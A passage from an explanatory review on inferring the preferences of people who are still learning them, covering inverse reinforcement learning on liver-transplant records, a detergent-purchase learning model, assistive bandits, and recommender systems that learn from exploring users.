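Hüyük and colleagues present two ways to recover the beliefs. The first assumes that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule after each outcome. It repeatedly simulates judgements of the outcomes, keeping these judgements consistent with the choices, and uses them to improve its estimates of the starting belief and the true weights. The second assumes only that beliefs usually change in small steps. It can describe learners who do not follow Bayes' rule, but it recovers only the path of their beliefs, not the true weights.

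The researchers applied the second method to American records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 donated organs and treated each as a choice between the patient who received it and two others on the waiting list at the time. They used eight features, including age, life support and three blood measurements: creatinine, bilirubin and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots.

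In 2000, creatinine and INR were the least important features. Both became much more important over the following decade, after the MELD score, which ranks patients by creatinine, INR and bilirubin, was introduced in 2002. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions that the score does not reflect. It rose again after these exceptions were limited in 2015. The method was given no information about these events. Bilirubin fits this pattern less well, because its importance did not start to rise until 2008.

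These results show that the method can detect real changes in behaviour, but the changes may have little to do with learning. A doctor who has come to believe that INR matters and a doctor who is following a new rule will choose the same patient. The analysis also didn't use data on which patients survived, so it can't show that the doctors were responding to outcomes. Hüyük and colleagues say that their method describes how people effectively behave, not necessarily what they really intend. They also warn against running it on a record and then looking for events to explain whatever trends appear.

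They could measure accuracy only with simulated decision-makers, who chose among real patients using known weights. In one simulation, the decision-maker weighted all the features equally for the first half of the record and then switched to the true weights. The total error in the inferred beliefs was 0.15 for the second method and 0.26 for ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the weights never change. The difference was smaller for simulated decision-makers who learned gradually.

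T-REX, which assumes that later behaviour is better, did far worse at finding the true weights than guessing that they were all equal. If later patients are sicker, results may get worse even while the decisions improve.

Both methods for recovering beliefs are slow because they rely on many rounds of simulation. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method for learners who update only after a batch of choices. Each choice implies that the chosen option had a higher estimated value, including any bonus for uncertainty, than every other option. The method replaces the unseen rewards with their expected values and finds the smallest weights that satisfy all these inequalities. In a test with film ratings, it took about 15 seconds, versus about 147 for the Bayesian method of Hüyük and colleagues. The learners in this test were programs that recommended films, though the ratings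 came from real people.

### Learning about detergent

Shoppers learn about products by using them and seeing advertisements. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane (1996) modeled this learning in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* and fitted the model to supermarket records of households buying detergent. The model is structural, meaning its parameters describe tastes and beliefs, not just patterns in the purchases.

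In the model, each brand has a true average quality that shoppers don't know. A household starts with a normal distribution over the possible qualities. Each use of the brand gives it a noisy signal of the quality, and each advertisement gives it another, with a different amount of noise. The household combines these signals by Bayes' rule. If its current estimate m has variance s² and a new signal x has variance n², then

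new estimate = (m/s² + x/n²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/n²)

new variance = 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/n²)

Suppose a household thinks a new brand's quality is 5, with a variance of 4. One wash gives a signal of 8, also with a variance of 4, which raises the estimate to 6.5 and lowers its variance to 2. If the same signal had come from an advertisement with a variance of 16, the estimate would have risen only to 5.6, with a variance of 3.2. The household would need four such advertisements to learn as much as it does from one wash.

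The household then compares the brands by their expected utility:

expected utility = w × [m − r × (m² + s² + u²)] − c × price

Here u² is the variance of the signal from a single use, w is how much the household cares about quality, c is how much it cares about price, and r is its dislike of risk. If r is positive, a household will prefer a familiar brand to an unfamiliar one with the same estimated quality and price. In this model, the household may avoid the unfamiliar brand only because it is unsure of its quality, but an observer who treated the household as a noisy optimizer would conclude that it dislikes the brand.

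The household's choice also includes some random error, as in Boltzmann choice. The observer sees the purchases, the prices and which television advertisements the household could have seen, but not what the household learned from any wash or advertisement. The method averages over the signals the household might have received and jointly estimates the true qualities, starting beliefs, signal noise and tastes that make all the histories most probable.

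Price plays much the same role here as the cost of clicks in an auction. If households give up a brand when it costs slightly more, they probably don't think it is much better than the alternatives. Differences in advertising also help, because an advertisement can change what a household believes about a brand without changing the brand.

Erdem and Keane estimated two versions of the model. In one, households consider only their next purchase. In the other, they also value what they could learn from trying a brand, so they may buy it as an experiment. The second version fitted the data better, but both led to similar conclusions. Households disliked risk, which discouraged them from trying unfamiliar brands. Advertising had little immediate effect but a strong cumulative one.

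The learning model also fitted the purchases better than more flexible formulas based on past behaviour, and it better predicted purchases that the researchers had not used to fit it. This is good evidence that experience affects what people buy in roughly the way the model describes. It does not show that the estimated qualities or tastes are correct, because the researchers had no independent measure of either.

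### Why good predictions are not enough

The studies differ in what the researchers could compare their results with:

| Record | Were the true preferences known? | What the researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bing bids, one week | No | Whether some value made the regret small |
| Laboratory auctions and games | Yes | The error in the inferred value |
| Bing bids, two weeks | No | Predictions of later bids |
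| Liver transplants | No | Agreement with known changes in policy |
| Detergent purchases | No | Fit and predictions of later purchases |

Each kind of data also limits what an observer can infer. Auction and supermarket data include prices, so preferences can be expressed in money. The transplant records contain no prices, so Hüyük and colleagues report only how important each feature is relative to the others. In the laboratory study, the inferred values can be checked, but these were payments in coins, and no player had to find out whether they liked them. In half of the sessions, players had to work out what a click was worth, which is the closest the study comes to people discovering their own tastes.

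The low-value players show how a model could predict behaviour well and still be wrong about preferences. Under the second-price rule, players for whom a click was worth 21 coins bid, on average, as if it were worth about 29. A model that assumed a value of 29 might predict their next bids accurately. But if a program used that figure to buy them extra clicks at 25 coins each, they would lose 4 coins on every click.

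## How can a machine help someone who is still finding out what they like?

A machine that acts for a newcomer has to infer preferences that its own actions help her discover. It can send her to a café she would have missed, or keep her away from one she would have come to love. An observer who only watches her can't change which cafés she tries.

In an "assistance game", a person and a machine pursue the same reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) sets out the standard definition, in which the person already knows this function and only the machine has to learn it. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Lawrence Chan recalls finding this assumption strange, because people often can't tell whether they like a food such as durian until they try it. In the assistive bandit, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person therefore has to learn the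 reward function too.

### The machine has the final say

In each round, the person proposes an arm, based on which arms the machine has pulled and how much she enjoyed the results. The machine then pulls that arm or a different one. She sees which arm it pulled and gets the reward, but the machine's only data are her proposals and its own pulls. Similarly, the newcomer might tell an app where she wants lunch, and the app might book a table there or somewhere else.

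If the app always did as she asked, she would do exactly as well as she would alone. The question is when the app can help her do better, given that it doesn't know how any lunch tasted.

This is easy if she already knows the cafés and only makes random errors. The app can book whichever café she has proposed most often. If she proposes the best café with probability f* and café i with probability fᵢ, Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret, over any number of lunches, is at most

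Σ gapᵢ ÷ (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where the sum covers the inferior cafés. The regret is finite because the chance that a worse café leads the count shrinks exponentially as the proposals accumulate.

Suppose the bakery, harbour and station are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to her, and she proposes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The bound is then about 6.3. If the app just obeyed her, she would lose 0.11 per lunch, or 110 over a thousand lunches.

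No strategy can keep regret finite in every ordinary bandit, even if the player sees all the rewards. A machine that helps a learner has no more information than that player, so its task is at least as hard.

### Making sure that every option gets a chance

The machine can still bring a learner's average regret down to zero if she proposes the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. This condition is fairly weak. A greedy learner meets it, although she may get stuck on a bad arm when she is alone.

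In the proof, the machine sets aside some rounds for exploration, in which it pulls each arm in turn, whatever she proposes. These rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm she has proposed most often.

For instance, the app could explore on lunches 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 lunches, it would have explored on 100 of them, or 1%, and that share would keep falling. Those 100 lunches would have included at least 33 visits to each of three cafés. Because she keeps getting new evidence about every café, her averages approach the true values, and she eventually proposes the best café more often than any other.

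The machine explores for a learner who explores too little, and it filters out the random errors in her proposals. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the app has to book some lunches that it predicts she will dislike.

### How copying can trap a learner

A machine that only copies the person's most frequent proposal, without exploring, can fail permanently. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner choosing between two arms, one of known value.

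Suppose a newcomer knows that the bakery is always worth 0.5 to her. The harbour café is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest, so it is better on average. She proposes the harbour first, and the lunch is worth 0. Her average for the harbour is now 0, so she proposes the bakery next. The app has now counted one proposal for each place, and if it settles ties by her latest proposal, it books the bakery. She learns nothing about the harbour from that lunch, so she keeps proposing the bakery forever. This happens to at least 20% of such newcomers, who then lose an average of 0.3 per lunch.

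A greedy newcomer could have made the same mistake without the app, but the app can also make it permanent for someone who would otherwise have corrected it. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 will still propose the harbour 5% of the time after the bad lunch, and she would eventually discover how good it is if she were choosing alone. But the app treats these proposals as errors and overrules them, so the chance that she never eats at the harbour again is more than 85%.

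In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan calls this failure the paper's main result. The rule that leaves only finite regret when someone knows what she wants can stop someone who is still learning from finding out what she wants.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

A better learner does not always do better with help, and win-stay-lose-shift is an example. A newcomer who follows this rule switches cafés whenever a lunch disappoints her. If two cafés please her 80% and 60% of the time, she leaves the better one after a fifth of her visits and the worse one after two-fifths. So in the long run she eats only two-thirds of her lunches at the better café, and her regret grows in proportion to time.

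When an app makes the bookings, the same habit fully reveals her experience, because each proposal shows whether she liked the last lunch. The app can then book any café to test next. Each reward reaches it one day late, but in time for the next decision, so it can follow any bandit strategy, including the best possible one. Chan and colleagues therefore prove that she and the app together can match the lowest regret that any learner could achieve alone.

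Her proposals don't have to be sensible. The app could do equally well if she proposed the first café on the list after every good lunch and the second after every bad one.

The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the person always follows the rule. If she enjoys lunches to different degrees, returning to one shows only that it was good enough. The original paper calls the result surprising, but Chan's later review calls it "pretty obvious" that informing a partner can be worth more than choosing well alone.

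### How much the proposals have to reveal

We can express this in bits of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if yes and no are equally likely. The mutual information I between the best arm and the person's proposals is the number of bits by which the proposals reduce uncertainty about which arm is best.

Suppose that each of N arms is equally likely to be the best at the start, and that in round t the machine pulls an inferior arm with probability at most f(t). Then

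I(best arm; proposals up to round t) ≥ (1 − f(t)) × log₂ N − 1

With 1,024 films and an error rate of at most 10%, the person's proposals must carry at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. If each proposal revealed only whether she liked the last film, she would have to watch at least eight. She would probably need far more, because the bound does not show that eight bits are enough. With four cafés and the same error rate, the bound is only 0.8 bits. With two cafés, the bound is never above zero, whatever the error rate, so it is uninformative.

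The learner can't reveal a preference for an arm she hasn't tried, so her proposals contain information about the best arm only if the machine has let her try enough arms. Chan and colleagues conclude that a machine that always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best can't achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with time.

### What happened in simulations

Chan and colleagues looked for good strategies for the machine by simulating 50 rounds of the four-arm bandit they used to test inference from five choices. Choosing at random would lose 15 points on average.

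Calculating the best strategy exactly is difficult. In an ordinary assistance game, the machine needs a probability distribution over what the person wants. Here, according to Chan's post-mortem, it needs a distribution over the person's own beliefs about what she wants. Instead of calculating the strategy exactly, the researchers trained a neural network with a memory, using a separate network for each kind of learner. The training program could use the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network's only inputs were proposals and pulls.

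The machine's help significantly reduced regret over 100,000 simulated runs for learners using epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit rule. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner lost 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner, which followed the Gittins index rule. In theory, the learner and machine together should have done at least as well as the best unassisted learner, but training found only an approximately optimal strategy. For the same reason, help made the Gittins learner slightly worse.

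The researchers also measured how much each learner's first five proposals revealed about which arm was best. They included less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Learners whose proposals revealed more had lower regret when helped (correlation −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help, because the machine can learn little from a random proposal about what the learner has experienced. Randomness can keep someone learning alone from getting stuck, but a machine can do the exploring for them.

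When the machine assumed that the learner was a noisy optimizer, four of the five kinds of learner, all except the upper credible limit learner, did worse than with no help. For the win-stay-lose-shift learner, this assumption led to about twice as much regret as the correct model. An assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner could also do harm.

### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the task, the machine starts each round by either pulling an arm itself or letting the person pull one. It can learn about her preferences only by letting her pull, but she may choose badly whenever it does.

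The trained machine usually went through three phases. It first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that the person could form a good estimate of each. Then it let her choose and observed which arm she favoured. It pulled that arm itself for the remaining rounds.

A machine trained to help a noisy optimizer, someone who knows the options but sometimes picks the wrong one, skipped exploration because that person would learn nothing from it. If the person is still learning, it would be a mistake for the machine to start by just watching her choose, because her early choices would reflect what she happened to have tried.

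In a third version, the person and the machine took turns. In both alternatives, the machine's help reduced regret for epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and the upper credible limit rule. But win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage because the machine could no longer learn from a proposal and then overrule it.

All these learners were simulated, and the machine was trained on the exact rule each one followed. Chan's review says the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that even a small application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger. It also points out that training a network on simulations avoids the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical system.

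A follow-up paper, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), shows that a correct model of the learner doesn't guarantee that a machine's help will be useful. The simulated learner gave losses extra weight and misjudged probabilities. The machine knew the exact form of this bias and tried to correct for it when estimating the value of the rewards, since it could see only which kind of reward came up. When the riskier of two arms was better, help raised the average total over 300 rounds from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not quite statistically significant. When the safer arm was better, the learner's caution happened to suit the environment, and help lowered the total from 161.4 to 159.2, which was significant. In real life, a machine would also have to decide whether caution is an error or part of what the person wants.

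### When the machine can only make suggestions

The assistive bandit lets the machine overrule the person. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) argues that this is unreasonable in some settings, such as medicine. If the person makes the final choice, the machine can only influence it.

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested this with 52 people, who each played six slot machines that paid between 0 and 4 points. Each person played alone and with each of four programs. When playing with a program, they chose a machine in each of 30 rounds, saw the program's suggestion and then made a final choice. Two of the programs were epsilon-greedy, one with ε at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. The other two were UCB and a "horizon-aware" version of it, whose bonus for uncertainty shrinks to zero by the last round.

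People playing alone lost an average of 23 points compared with always playing the best machine. UCB also lost 23 and the horizon-aware version 22, while the epsilon-greedy programs lost 36 and 40. Only the horizon-aware program improved people's results, and teams using it also did better on average than the program alone. Teams using ordinary UCB lost about 6 points more, although the two programs differed by only 1 point on their own. The 0.1-greedy program did much worse than UCB on its own. People did slightly better with it than with UCB, but the difference in their results was not statistically significant.

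People immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions seemed to affect their later choices. When people played alone, they took 5.4 rounds on average to choose a machine that the horizon-aware program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. A program that judged each suggestion by whether the person accepted it at once would miss most of this effect.

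Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with a program that explores as they do. They sorted the players by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring. In the first group, 57% got their best result with the horizon-aware program. In the second, 16% did best with that program and 39% with the 0.1-greedy program. This evidence is weak, because luck has a large effect on a single game of 30 rounds, and the second group's average regret was about the same with both programs.

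The study used real learners, but they were learning about slot machines, not their own tastes, and the programs had access to every payoff. An app without data on how lunch tasted to the user would have less to base its suggestions on.

A machine that can't overrule a person may also have to choose between teaching her and getting the best result today. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti and Donahue (2025) study an algorithm that selects which features a person can consider when making a decision. A more informative feature may lead to worse decisions than a familiar one until the person learns how much it matters. They find that the algorithm chooses the informative feature more often when it gives more weight to future decisions or when the person learns faster.

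### If the person already knows what they want

Most work on assistance games still assumes that the person knows the reward function. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of these games. In each round, the person sees her current preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward they share.

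| | Assistive bandit | Slot-machine study | 2026 assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know the rewards? | No, she learns them | No, she learns them | Yes |
| Does the machine see the rewards it helps to earn? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who makes the final choice? | The machine | The person | Each chooses an action |

The 2026 game is difficult because the person can communicate what she wants only through a limited set of actions. Suppose she wants fish on 50% of days, soup on 30% and salad on 20%, but her remote control has only two buttons. The best arrangement is to use one button for fish and the other for soup, which gets her the right dish 80% of the time. At the start, neither she nor the machine knows what each button will mean.

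The algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed arrangement would have earned. In the example, that means the right dish on at least 51% of days. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved by an efficient randomized algorithm.

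The person's algorithm works out a joint plan and rarely changes it, while the machine's algorithm adapts quickly after each change. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% target then grows at most about as fast as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a series of actions, the bound improves to about √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

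These guarantees are much stronger than those for the assistive bandit, but they apply to a person who knows her preference in every round and follows a prescribed algorithm. They do not cover a newcomer who presses "fish" to find out whether she likes it.

### Helping people find words for what they want

An assistant that can talk to people can also help them learn what they like by showing them examples or explaining the options. Asking them what they want is only useful if they already know. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and material. Everyone was unsure about at least one feature and asked for examples or an explanation. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

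The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show that people would have been happy with the sweater they described. Some may have written something just because they were asked again.

They also tested five language models on simulated shoppers who became aware of their preferences only when the assistant asked the right question, showed an example or explained a technical term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all their preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help them discover those preferences in five turns of conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any product category, though newer models may do better.

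Developers can train a model to help users discover what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from vague to specific. A user may know that they want a poem about an animal, but realise that they want one about a cat only after the model writes about pets or mentions cats. The training rewards the model for each wish it helps the user discover and penalises very long replies. The trained models offered varied options while the user was unsure, then refined one as their wishes became clearer, much as the machine in the bandit explored before it settled. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, the trained model improved their satisfaction and reduced the time they needed.

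Both sets of simulated users start with preferences that only need uncovering. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. If an app shows a newcomer only cafés by the water and she decides she likes a sea view, her choices alone can't show whether the app discovered that preference or helped create it.

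## What can a recommender learn from users who are exploring?

In the assistive bandit, the app could overrule the newcomer and book a different café. A recommender system, such as the one behind a video app, can only make suggestions. Suppose the newcomer's app suggests one café at a time. If she accepts, she eats there and finds out how good the lunch is; otherwise she learns nothing about that café. As before, the app gets no data on how much she enjoyed a lunch.

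Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) ask in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* whether a system can still find the user's favourite item. They argue that real platforms face this problem because users don't know in advance which of millions of videos they will like, and few rate what they have watched. An "item" in their model can be a whole category, so the system can recommend it repeatedly without showing the same video again.

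### What yes and no reveal

The user in this model keeps a confidence interval for each item:

average so far ± √(2α log(ρn) / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of recommendations she has accepted, and nᵢ is the number for item i. The constant α sets how willing she is to explore. The factor ρ can vary over time, for example with how often she has accepted the system's suggestions. She rejects an item only if another is clearly better, meaning the top of the rejected item's interval is no higher than the bottom of the other's.

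Suppose α and ρ are both 1, and the worth of each lunch varies around its café's average with a standard deviation of 1. The newcomer has accepted 64 lunches at the bakery and 36 at the harbour. Her intervals extend 0.38 on either side of the bakery's average and 0.51 on either side of the harbour's. She therefore rejects the harbour only if its average is at least 0.89 below the bakery's.

If the app initially thinks that the difference between the two averages is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2, it gives the harbour a 50% chance of having the higher average. If she accepts the harbour, this chance rises to only 69%, because she would also accept it if it seemed equally good or somewhat worse. A rejection lowers the chance to zero. The app learns even less when she accepts a café she has never tried, because she always accepts the first time.

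A rejection shows only what a diner currently believes about a café. If two cafés are equally good and she has eaten once at each, there is about a 10% chance that she will reject one of them, and she may refuse it ten times in a row because of one bad lunch.

### Why certainty takes so long

Suppose two women both value the bakery at 1. The first values the harbour at slightly more than 1, and the second values it at −3. The first woman's first lunch at the harbour is terrible and worth only −3 to her, which is what the second woman gets from a typical lunch there. Both now reject the harbour whenever the app suggests it, so the app can't distinguish them.

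The first woman will eventually try the harbour café again, because the interval for a neglected café slowly widens as she accepts other lunches. But if her average for the bakery stays at 1, this takes about 2,100 accepted lunches. Bad luck as extreme as hers, four standard deviations below average, is rare. Luck five standard deviations below average is about 110 times rarer, but the rejections then last about 120 times longer. To make its chance of being misled ten times smaller, the app must therefore wait roughly ten times longer.

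Yao and colleagues use a pair of users like this to prove a lower limit on the number of recommendations a system needs. When α is 1, finding the best item with an error probability of δ takes on the order of 1/δ recommendations, and no method can do substantially better in every case. Someone who saw the rewards and could choose any café would try the harbour a few more times. Their chance of being misled would shrink exponentially with the number of visits, so the number needed would grow only as log(1/δ).

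For an error probability δ of 0.01, 1/δ is 100 and log(1/δ) is 4.6. For 0.001, they are 1,000 and 6.9. These figures ignore the constants, which depend on the number of items and how close the best two are, so they show how the number of lunches the app needs grows as δ shrinks, but not the number itself.

### Giving the user experience first

Yao and colleagues present a two-phase method. In the first phase, the system recommends one item until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next. Once she has rejected every item, it starts again. It does not rule out any items yet, because this phase is meant to give her experience without too many rejected recommendations.

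Once she has accepted enough recommendations, the system starts treating her rejections as reliable. It always recommends the remaining item that she has accepted least often, and drops an item as soon as she rejects it, until only its final answer is left. With α and ρ at 1, the proof requires 2K/δ acceptances in the first phase, where K is the number of items and δ is the error probability. For three cafés and an error probability of 0.01, that is 600 lunches.

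The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated problems for each setting. The best item was half a standard deviation better than the next best. With δ at 0.01, the methods found the best item this often:

| Number of items | Recommendations used by the two-phase method | Two-phase method | Standard method that treats answers as rewards | Recommending evenly and counting acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
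| 2 | 437 | 100% | 99.8% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 940 | 100% | 95.9% | 70.1% |
| 20 | 4,017 | 100% | 94.7% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 20,344 | 100% | 93.0% | 13.0% |

The last column shows that acceptances alone reveal little. The method that counted them made as many recommendations as the two-phase method, but it was usually wrong when there were 100 items.

The number of extra recommendations needed for greater certainty depended on the problem. With two items, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the total only from 405 to 437, because the user needed most of those recommendations to tell the items apart anyway. With 100 items, halving δ from 0.01 to 0.005 nearly doubled the total, to 40,246.

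More exploratory users were easier to learn from in some cases and harder in others. With 100 items and δ = 0.005, raising α from 1 to 2 reduced the number of recommendations the system needed from 40,246 to 25,537. With two items, it increased the number from 512 to 1,023. More exploratory users gain experience faster, but they take longer to reject anything.

The two-phase method may also be more cautious than necessary. In one test with less exploratory users and 100 items, a much shorter first phase cut the number of recommendations from 238,579 to 8,660, and the method still found the best item 99.9% of the time. The lower limit concerns the worst case, which randomly generated problems rarely resemble.

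People also give careless answers. In simulations where users answered at random 10% of the time, the system dropped an item only after several rejections. It still met its accuracy target in all eight settings tested.

### When items share features

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) model an item's value as a weighted sum of its features, as Guha and colleagues did. The user doesn't know the weights. In each round, the system offers her two items and sees which one she picks.

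Her uncertainty u about an item depends on how much experience she has with its features. If each film had only one feature, u would be 1/√n, where n is the number of films with that feature that she had seen. After 100 thrillers and 4 westerns, her uncertainty would be 0.1 for a thriller and 0.5 for a western.

The model does not specify how she estimates the weights. It requires only that, with high probability, her error about an item's value in round t is at most a constant times

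t^γ₁ × u

The parameter γ₁ describes how fast she learns, with a higher number meaning slower learning. She then picks the item with the higher total of

estimated value + β × u

The second term is an exploration bonus, like the one in UCB. Its multiplier β can change in any way from round to round, as long as its size stays below a constant times t^γ₂, so γ₂ limits how strongly she explores. A negative β makes her cautious.

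If she expects a thriller to be worth 0.6 and a western 0.5, a β of 1 gives totals of 0.7 and 1.0, so she picks the western. With β at −1, the totals are 0.5 and 0, and she picks the thriller.

Both parameters must be below 1/2. Her uncertainty shrinks at best as 1/√t, so at 1/2 or above the errors might never disappear.

### Searching for the weights

The system keeps track of a region that should contain the true weights. If a user who knew her tastes picked a tense film over a funny one, she would show that she gives more weight to tension than to humour. The system could then discard the part of the region where humour has more weight. It would learn quickly if it chose each pair to split the region where it is widest. With five features, 400 comparisons would reduce the error to at most about 0.002, on a scale where the full set of weights has length 1.

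A user who is still learning may pick the wrong film, so the system discards less, leaving a margin for the largest error she could plausibly make. If that margin is too wide for her answer to be of much use, the system instead gives her more experience by offering two films that both involve the feature she knows least about, in opposite directions. She learns about that feature whichever she picks. After a set number of rounds, the system recommends the film that looks best.

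If γ is the larger of γ₁ and γ₂ and there are d features, Yao and colleagues prove that the system's regret over T rounds grows at most about as fast as

d² × T^(1/2 + γ)

Halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds when γ is close to 0, ten times as many when γ is 0.2, and about a thousand times as many when γ is 0.4. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee total regret below a constant times (d − 1)√T. This lower bound nearly matches the upper bound's growth over time when γ is close to 0, but it leaves open how low regret can be when users learn more slowly.

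Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, partly answer this question for a different kind of preference, in which value decreases in every direction from a single best point. They assume that the user's errors shrink over time whatever the system recommends. If the errors shrink as 1/√t, as they do for someone who averages independent experiences, they do not affect how fast regret grows. If they shrink only as 1/t^0.25, regret must grow at least as fast as T^0.75 in the worst case, even if the system knows how fast the errors shrink. The 2022 bound has the same power of T when γ is 0.25.

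The 2022 simulations compared the search with three methods designed for users who already know their preferences. The search had the lowest regret, though with 10 or 20 features its advantage appeared only in longer runs. One of the other methods did fairly well when the user had plenty of experience with every feature, but much worse when she had little experience with some. Each result came from ten runs on a single set of weights, with a user whose exploration bonuses were random.

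### Do real users explore like this?

The 2021 model assumes that people accept an item when they are unsure about it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, whose results suggest the opposite. Over six months, they asked roughly 1,000 users how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and how sure they were.

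Users were less likely to watch films they felt unsure about. The chance of watching was about 3 percentage points lower at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest, which is about the same difference as for a 2.7-point drop in expected rating on a scale from 0 to 5. This is only a correlation. Users were also less sure about less popular films, which may be harder to find or come up less often in conversation.

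If people do avoid the unfamiliar, as the detergent buyers seemed to, a rejection may mean only that they don't know the item. A system that drops items after a rejection would then discard some that users would have loved. The 2022 model allows for cautious users, but it assumes they always choose one of the two items, while a real user can close the app without choosing either.

Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, also don't assume that the learner is optimistic. Their learner normally follows its own estimates, but with some probability it may explore in any way. The system steers the learner with payments. They prove a bound on the system's regret that grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, compared with √T for a learner that never explores.

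### When the recommendation itself has an effect

In both models by Yao and colleagues, users learn about an item only by consuming it or similar ones. On MovieLens, users also seemed to learn from the recommendation itself. In one comparison, they watched 1.2% of the films in a control group, 1.4% of similar films that the researchers had only asked them about, and 3.2% of similar films in the group from which the site made its recommendations.

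Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* that when users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them slightly more certain and moved their expected rating slightly towards the site's prediction. They also report that this information affected choices more than simply drawing attention to a film did, particularly among less experienced users. If someone chooses a film because the site predicted she would like it, her choice is poor evidence that the prediction was right.

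Recommendations may also change what people like, which neither model allows for. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from drifting. They might reject a film they would enjoy. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) studies how this resistance and the recommendations affect each other over time.

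Both models also assume that the system wants to find what is best for the user. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) analyses sellers who may prefer that customers do not learn. Suppose a diner overrates soup by 1 and underrates fish by 1. If a restaurant sells her only a set menu with equal amounts of both, her errors cancel out and the meal is as good as she expected. She can eat there for years without correcting either belief, and an observer could learn little from her repeat visits about which dish she would prefer if she knew them better.

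### The missing test

Yao and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated users. Recent experiments on live users have addressed other questions. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports one with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This result shows that recommendation quality matters, but it does not show whether a system infers preferences better when it treats its users as learners.

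Researchers could test this on a site like MovieLens, where users rate films after watching them. They could hide the ratings from the system, let it infer each person's favourite kind of film from what that person accepts and rejects, and then compare its inferences with the ratings.

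## Can an observer tell learning apart from noise and from changing tastes?

A system that treats its users as learners will misread people who already know what they like. Before choosing a method, an observer therefore needs a way to tell whether a person is learning.

Suppose a woman has lunch at café A on Monday, café B on Tuesday and café A again on Wednesday. She may have gone to B by mistake, perhaps because she mixed up two streets. She may have felt like something different that day, or she may have gone to find out what B was like.

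Simple versions of these explanations give the three lunches different probabilities. If her choices vary only through random error, and she picks A 80% of the time and B otherwise, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.8%. If her taste changes instead, suppose that each morning she has an even chance of keeping yesterday's taste, and otherwise gets a new one that favours A 80% of the time. The probability is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 3.2%. If she is exploring, she might try the cafés in random order and return to the one she liked better. If she is equally likely to prefer either, the probability is 25%.

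An observer who initially considered the three explanations equally likely would now give exploration 61%, random error 31% and changing taste 8%. Three lunches are too few to settle the question, and the figures depend on the details of each explanation. For example, if she got a new taste every morning, changing taste would predict the same lunches as random error.

### What a longer record could show

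If her choices vary through random error, her chance of switching from one day to the next is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and it stays the same from week to week. If her taste changes, the chance is also constant, at 16%, but her visits to B come in runs. She has a 60% chance of going to B the day after a lunch there and only a 10% chance the day after a lunch at A, whereas with random error the chance is 20% in both cases. If she is exploring, she usually switches less as she learns.

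The explanations also differ in how she responds to a bad lunch and to having little time left in town:

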